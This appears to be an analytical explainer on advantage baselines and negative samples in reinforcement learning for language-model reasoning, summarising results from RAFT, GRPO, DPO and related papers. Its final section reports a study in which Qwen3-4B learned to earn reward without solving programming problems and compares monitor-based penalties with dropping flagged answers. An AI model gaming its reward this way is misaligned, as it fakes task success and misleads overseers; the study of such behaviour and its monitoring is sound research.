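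Positive-only training can come close to GRPO in average accuracy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, which samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and cap. They trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampling four answers per problem, and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

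| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++, which learns only from correct answers, finished within a point of GRPO on both models and beat REINFORCE, which also learns from wrong ones. Penalizing wrong answers can therefore be worse than ignoring them if the weights are poorly chosen. On a problem that a model solves 5 percent of the time, rewards of +1 and −1 make the updates about five times as noisy as those from positive-only training, after adjusting for scale.

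RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, by which time its entropy had fallen sharply, and GRPO later overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues relaxed the cap on probability increases for the Llama model, entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training. Other ways of preserving entropy may therefore provide some of the benefit of penalties.

The cap also mattered more than earlier work had suggested. RAFT with probability ratios but no cap did worse than plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had concluded that the cap was unnecessary because it rarely took effect. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the rare cases where it would take effect cause most of the harm when it is removed.

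In earlier work on human preferences, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that only raise the probability of preferred responses with methods that also penalize other responses or sample new ones during training. The second group generally did better, especially when the best responses were unlikely under the original model. When the best responses were already likely, simple supervised training could work well. This may be why RAFT does well on mathematics problems that a model can often solve within four attempts.

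### Testing the baseline itself

Removing the negative weights is the same as removing the baseline only when rewards are 1 and 0. With rewards of +1 and −1, failures keep their negative weights even without a baseline. With rewards between 5 and 7, removing the baseline gives bad responses positive weights, whereas positive-only training ignores them.

Xiong and colleagues came closer to a direct test of the baseline. Starting from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, they either subtracted the group's mean reward or removed groups in which every answer was wrong, every answer was correct, or both. These are the resulting weights for groups of four:

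| Correct answers | REINFORCE | Group mean subtracted | All-wrong groups removed | All-wrong and all-correct groups removed | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Removed | Removed | 0 |
| 1 | +1, −1 | +1.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 3 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −1.5 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 | Removed | 0 |

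On the Llama model, removing the all-wrong groups raised the training reward the most. Removing only the all-correct groups did little, while removing both kinds gave a slightly better reward and more stable entropy. This last version averaged 28.5 accuracy on the benchmarks, about the same as GRPO's 28.4. Subtracting the group mean did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it drops groups with no correct answer.

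The weights in the table make this conclusion less certain. Subtracting the group mean also gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero, so it should have brought the same benefit. Its weights differ from GRPO's by only about 15 percent, yet GRPO did much better than plain REINFORCE. Dividing by the standard deviation probably doesn't explain this, because it made little difference in another of their tests. Random variation between runs or some other difference in the setup may be responsible. The finding that all-wrong groups do harm is more credible, because NOPO's results also support it.

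Even this test included no run without a baseline in the usual sense, because rewards of +1 and −1 already correspond to a constant baseline of 0.5. Zeng et al. and Hao et al. also compared one baseline with another, and Arnal et al. raised and lowered the baseline in training on stale samples.

Positive-only training with rewards of 1 and 0 is the closest of these experiments to REINFORCE without a baseline. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, its average accuracy was 0.2 to 0.8 points lower than GRPO's. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on MATH, it was 2.2 points below GRPO on pass@1 and 4.3 points below on pass@256. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may account for part of these gaps. All of these runs graded answers only as right or wrong, so they don't test how much a baseline matters when bad responses also earn positive rewards.

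## Whether a baseline focuses learning on what distinguishes good outputs

Another argument for baselines is that they should focus learning on the properties that are more common in correct answers. Every sampled answer has many properties, such as its opening phrase, its method and whether it checks the result. Without a baseline, training on a correct answer makes all of them more likely, even those that didn't help it succeed. With a baseline, training on wrong answers makes their properties less likely, which partly offsets the increase for properties that correct and wrong answers share.

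A feature is *distinctive* if it is more common in high-reward than in low-reward outputs for the same prompt, and *neutral* if its presence is unrelated to reward. The claim is that subtracting a baseline removes the push on neutral features and keeps the push on distinctive ones. This can be exactly right for a single batch, but most of the difference the baseline makes disappears over many batches.

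### Two features in a batch of eight

Suppose a policy answers a problem eight times and gets four answers right, with rewards of 1 and 0. It shows each of two features half the time, and each feature has its own logit. The score's entry for a feature is then +0.5 when an answer has the feature and −0.5 when it doesn't. Multiplying these entries by the weights and adding them up over the batch gives the push on each feature:

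| Feature | Correct answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Push, no baseline | Push, baseline 0.5 | Push, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Distinctive | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Without a baseline, only the correct answers contribute. For each feature, three of them have it and one doesn't, so each feature gets 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1. With a baseline of 0.5, the correct answers contribute +0.5 to each feature, and the wrong answers have a weight of −0.5. The wrong answers contribute −0.5 to the neutral feature, which most of them have, and +0.5 to the distinctive feature, which most of them lack.

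Without a baseline, the neutral feature rises because six answers have it, two more than the policy's probability predicts. The push on the feature equals this surplus multiplied by the difference between the average reward and the baseline. A baseline of 1, which means training only on failures, therefore pushes the feature down as hard as having no baseline pushes it up. The push disappears only when the baseline equals the average reward, so negative weights alone are not enough to remove it.

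The baseline matters far more when wrong answers also earn positive rewards. If correct answers earn 6 and wrong ones earn 5, the neutral feature gets +11 without a baseline and the distinctive feature gets +1. With a baseline of 5.5, the neutral feature gets 0 and the distinctive feature still gets +1.

### Many batches

In other batches, the neutral feature will be less common than expected, and the push without a baseline will be negative. Over many fresh samples, the expected push on a feature is its covariance with the reward:

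expected push per answer = p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

Here p is the probability of the feature. If the distinctive feature's proportions in the example are typical, its expected push is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125 per answer, or +1 for a batch of eight. The neutral feature's expected push is zero with any baseline or none. With on-policy samples, a baseline therefore only makes the random movements of neutral features smaller, because there is no systematic bias towards them to correct.

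How much smaller depends on the rewards. The table assumes that every batch has four correct answers and that the policy stays fixed. The figures for the neutral feature are standard deviations.

| Rewards | Baseline | Distinctive feature after 100 batches, on average | Neutral feature, one batch | Neutral feature, 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | None | +100 | ±1.0 | ±10 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +100 | ±0.7 | ±7 |
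| 6 and 5 | None | +100 | ±7.8 | ±78 |
| 6 and 5 | 5.5 | +100 | ±0.7 | ±7 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the baseline reduces the drift by only about 30 percent. In 14 percent of batches, a neutral feature still gets a push of +1 or more, which is at least as large as the distinctive feature's average push. Without a baseline, this happens in 31 percent of batches. With rewards of 6 and 5, the baseline reduces the drift more than tenfold.

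In an actual run the policy changes, and nothing in the reward restores a neutral feature's original frequency once it has drifted. This drift can lead a model to settle on one of several equally good methods or opening phrases. A baseline slows this loss of variety but doesn't stop it.

When the samples come from another policy, the claim does describe a systematic effect. Without a baseline, positive rewards pull the model towards that policy's habits, including those that don't affect the reward. A baseline equal to the samples' average reward removes this pull.

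### Correlation and cause

A *spurious* feature is correlated with high reward in training but doesn't cause it. Suppose checking the arithmetic makes answers correct, and the policy often writes "as expected" after a check. If the phrase appears in three of four correct answers and one of four wrong ones, it has the same counts as the distinctive feature in the example, so by the same calculation it gets +1 with or without the baseline. Spurious features are distinctive by definition, so cancelling what correct and wrong answers share can't remove them.

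Random sampling gives some protection that the calculation leaves out. A language model's score compares each token with its probability given the text so far, not with its overall frequency. After a check, the policy sometimes writes the phrase and sometimes doesn't, and the answer is equally likely to be correct either way, so the expected update from choosing the phrase is zero. Each sampled token is in effect a small randomised experiment, with or without a baseline.

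This protection can fail when a model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of answers, and it doesn't apply to correlations in the prompts, because the policy doesn't sample prompts. A phrase can also become more likely because it shares parameters with a useful step.

Correlation can also make a useful step look harmful. Answers with mistakes give the model more to correct, so attempts at correction may be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose the policy's overall success rate on a problem is 50 percent, and that after a mistake it rechecks its work 90 percent of the time. After a mistake, it reaches a correct answer 35 percent of the time if it rechecks and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't.

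| Choice after the mistake | Probability | Chance of success | Average weight, baseline 0.5 | Average weight, baseline 0.335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.15 | +0.015 |
| Carry on | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.135 |

Both baselines give the same expected update, which makes rechecking more likely. With a baseline of 0.5, however, the updates from samples that recheck make rechecking less likely on average. The correction comes from the rare samples that carry on, which have larger scores and larger penalties. The baseline of 0.335, which is the average reward from this point in the answer onwards, gives each choice the right sign. A baseline for the whole answer is therefore an imprecise way to assign credit to steps within it.

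### Spurious steps in correct answers

A direct test of the claim would train two models that differ only in their baselines and measure how much neutral and distinctive features change in each. The experiments described below vary other things, such as which answers a model learns from or which parts of a wrong answer are penalised. Their results can be consistent with the claim or show its limits, but they don't isolate the baseline's effect.

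Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found support for the idea that wrong answers help a model unlearn irrelevant steps, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. Training instead on correct solutions sampled from a fine-tuned model worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But adding more of the model's own solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and it made results worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

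This probably happened because the grader checked only the final answer. In one problem, the model had to work out how much more money a girl needed for a 100-dollar wallet. Its accepted solution doubled the price to 200 dollars for no reason, never used the result and still reached the right answer. To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them, and often produced more steps of the same kind.

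Their remedy estimates the value of each step by sampling several ways to complete the solution from that point:

advantage of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

The second term is a baseline that depends on the solution so far. If a pointless step lowers the chance of success from 60 to 40 percent, its advantage is −0.2, even if the final answer is correct. In that case, a group-mean baseline would give the step the same positive weight as the rest of the solution.

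Most of the experiments used a version of this idea that required less computation. For each problem, the researchers sampled eight wrong answers and found the step in each from which the model was least likely to recover. They then used DPO to raise the probability of a correct solution and lower the probability of the wrong answer up to and including that step. The resulting accuracy matched fine-tuning on about eight times as much synthetic data. The method also improved accuracy by more than 6 percent in the experiment with inserted steps.

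Ordinary DPO, which compared whole correct answers with whole wrong ones, did no better than fine-tuning on the original solutions. Both versions learned from wrong answers, so the improvement seems to have come from locating the mistake. This is good evidence that learning works better when it concentrates on the steps that decide the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of subtracting one number from a whole answer's reward, which Setlur and colleagues did not test.

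Their theory doesn't depend on negative weights either. They prove that DPO on suitably chosen pairs of steps has the same optimum as fine-tuning in which each step is weighted in proportion to e^(advantage/β), where β is a positive constant. These weights are always positive, so bad steps become less likely only because the model shifts probability to better alternatives.

The method can also reinforce a spurious step if the estimated advantages are wrong. If nearly every completion contains the step and still reaches the right answer, the step appears valuable. Setlur and colleagues saw a related problem in a graph path-finding puzzle where only one token in each answer is hard to predict. Their method sharply reduced errors on new graphs when it started from a partly trained model, but when the model had already memorised its training examples, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning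 because the advantage estimates no longer singled out the difficult token.

### Wrong answers that resemble correct ones

If learning follows the differences between correct and wrong answers, the developer's choice of wrong answers matters. Suppose that the neutral feature in the batch of eight is tidy formatting, and that all four wrong answers are garbled, so none of them has it. With a baseline of 0.5, the push on formatting then rises from 0 to +1.5, more than the push on the distinctive feature. Wrong answers that look like correct ones would cancel the push on formatting and leave the mistake itself as the main difference.

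Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used GRPO to train a separate model to write such answers, which are well formatted, convincing and wrong. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Each pair combined a correct answer from the model itself with a wrong one. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

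| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are the sum of the seven scores divided by seven. Di and colleagues divide the sum by eight, so their printed averages are all lower than they should be, but the order is the same.

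Training on plausible wrong answers worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, as the claim implies, but it added only 0.3 to 0.6 points to what reinforcement learning had already achieved. The paper's introduction gives an average improvement of 2.03 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas the benchmark scores imply 0.5 points, or 1.2 percent. All of that gain comes from a 4.8-point rise on ARC, a set of science questions, and the average of the other six scores fell slightly.

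The plausible and ordinary wrong answers also differed in more than plausibility. The plausible ones mostly contained wrong facts or misapplied theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly contained errors of logic. A different model wrote the plausible answers, so any of its writing habits could become a distinctive feature. This may matter most for the Llama model, because a Qwen model wrote its wrong answers. The results are consistent with the idea that similar examples make mistakes easier to learn from, but the experiment had no condition without a baseline, and DPO doesn't use one in the usual sense.

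### Sound steps in wrong answers

A wrong answer can contain far more good reasoning than bad. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on long answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They trained one version on 19,000 correct answers and another on 19,000 wrong answers to the same problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
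|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Imitating only wrong answers gave most of the improvement. The long answers contained habits such as checking results and trying another method, which R1 uses whether or not it succeeds. These habits barely distinguish R1's right answers from its wrong ones, but they are very useful to a model that lacks them. A baseline focuses learning on what distinguishes the samples in a group, which can be a small part of what makes them all good. But in this experiment the model copied a stronger teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model would benefit from reinforcing its own wrong answers.

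A different concern in on-policy training is that penalizing wrong answers also penalizes the sound steps they share with correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update on one problem changed the probability of that problem's correct answers, resetting the model after each problem. For many problems, the correct answers became only slightly more likely, and for some they became less likely. Removing the negative weights often made the increases several times as large.

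One problem was to count the odd primes below 30, of which there are nine. A wrong answer used the right method and listed the primes correctly, but left 29 out of the final count. Deng and colleagues calculated which tokens in such wrong answers most hindered the learning of correct ones. These were often parts of sound steps, such as the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

A small increase in the probability of a correct answer isn't necessarily a problem, though. If two of eight answers are correct, a group-mean baseline gives the correct ones weights of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. A step that appears in all eight after the same text gets a total weight of 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The penalties on that step cancel its rewards, as claimed. Without them, the step would get +1.5, and the correct answer would become more likely without the policy getting any better at the decisive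 step.

A fall in the probability of correct answers is harder to justify. It suggests that the updates to similar steps don't cancel properly, perhaps because the wording before them differs. The squeezing effect, in which a penalty concentrates probability on the outputs that are already most likely, could also contribute.

Deng and colleagues then reduced the token penalties that did the most harm. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 39.8 with only positive weights, 41.1 with GRPO and 41.9 with these reduced penalties. One extra AIME problem accounts for most of the gain over GRPO. The other models improved by 0.9 to 2.4 points, but the largest of these gains came entirely from a 12.5-point rise on a single benchmark. Although the differences are small, the ordering of the three methods fits the view that penalties help overall but some fall on the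 wrong tokens.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. They sampled 32 answers to each of about 2,000 problems from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on this fixed set with a group-mean baseline. Two other models labeled the steps in each wrong answer, and the training halved the penalty on any step that both labeled correct. Halving these penalties raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark from 67.4 to 68.5. The original model scored 66.1, and fine-tuning it only on its correct answers lowered the score to 64.6.

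The improvement didn't depend on the exact reduction in the penalty. Even a small positive weight on the sound steps worked better than the full penalty, but too large a weight made the results worse. Deciding which steps are sound remains difficult. One of the two judging models accepted steps containing 55 percent of the tokens in wrong answers, while the steps both models accepted contained only 22 percent.

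Setlur and colleagues removed the reward for bad steps in good answers, while the two later groups removed the penalty for good steps in bad answers. Both problems arise because a single weight applies to the whole answer. A group-mean baseline relies on many comparisons to separate useful steps from the rest, and the step-level methods try to do this with fewer.

### Irrelevant cues in the prompt

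Some spurious features are in the prompt, so comparing several answers to the same prompt can't expose them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with the help of web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it isn't. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, such as a tag resembling a web index entry before each factual question.

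They then gave the trained models mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the models searched.

| Cue during training | Harder problems (DeepMath), with cue | Without cue | School problems (GSM8K), with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

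The largest difference was 39.2 percentage points. Adding the same cues at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 points for models trained without cues.

All the runs used GRPO with eight answers per question, so they all had a group-mean baseline. The baseline didn't prevent the effect because all eight answers follow the same prompt, so either all of them have the tag or none does. Comparing their rewards can show that searching was better than not searching, but not whether the model should search because of the question or because of the tag. The update can therefore strengthen searching's link to both.

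The effect didn't appear when the researchers put programming cues on the mathematics problems, perhaps because the model barely improved at mathematics and so never learned to use Python well. Programming cues on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue apparently also has to suggest the tool. For the answer-tag instruction, the increase on the harder problems was 21.7 points when the cue appeared only with factual questions, and 11.7 points when 80 percent of the questions with the cue were factual. At 70 percent and below, it was close to zero. Each setting had only one run of 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

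The problem was solved by changing the reward so that another language model judged every tool use and each unnecessary one reduced the reward by 0.5 points. With this change, the cues increased searching by at most 0.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that a baseline doesn't prevent a model from learning spurious cues, but it doesn't show whether a baseline makes the problem better or worse, because every run used one.

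### Penalising bad samples or dropping them

A comparison of two remedies for reward hacking comes closer to isolating what negative weights contribute. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems in a setting where it could earn the reward without solving the problem. Without intervention, the model learned to exploit this and did so about 79 percent of the time in later tests. The researchers then used a monitor to flag such answers during training. In some runs, they deducted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct answer earns. In others, they dropped flagged answers from training.

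With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalizing flagged answers kept reward hacking at about 0 percent, and dropping them from training kept it at 0.9 percent. But when training dropped them, hacking slowly increased during the run, even though no flagged answer contributed to an update. Related behaviour in the remaining answers also kept increasing.

For example, suppose a group has three correct answers, three flagged ones and two ordinary failures. A habit that often accompanies hacking appears in one correct answer and in all the flagged ones. The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The weights in each row add up to zero over the group, so the push on the habit is the sum of the weights of the answers that have it.

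| Treatment of flagged answers | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each flagged answer | Weight of each ordinary failure | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Dropping | +0.4 | None | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Dropping the flagged answers removes the evidence against the habit, and the one correct answer that has it then makes it more common.

This difference depends on the baseline. The penalty only lowers a flagged answer's reward to about 0, the same as an ordinary failure's. Without a baseline, the answer's weight would also be about 0, so penalising it would have almost the same effect as dropping it. Subtracting the group mean makes the weight negative. This supports the claim that negative weights let a model learn from what bad answers have in common, although the benchmark didn't include runs without a baseline and had only three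 runs per setting.

When the monitor made mistakes, penalizing flagged solutions still reduced hacking more than dropping them did with a monitor of the same accuracy, but it made the model worse at programming. Dropping a wrongly flagged solution only removes it from training, whereas penalizing it teaches the model to avoid whatever the solution did well.
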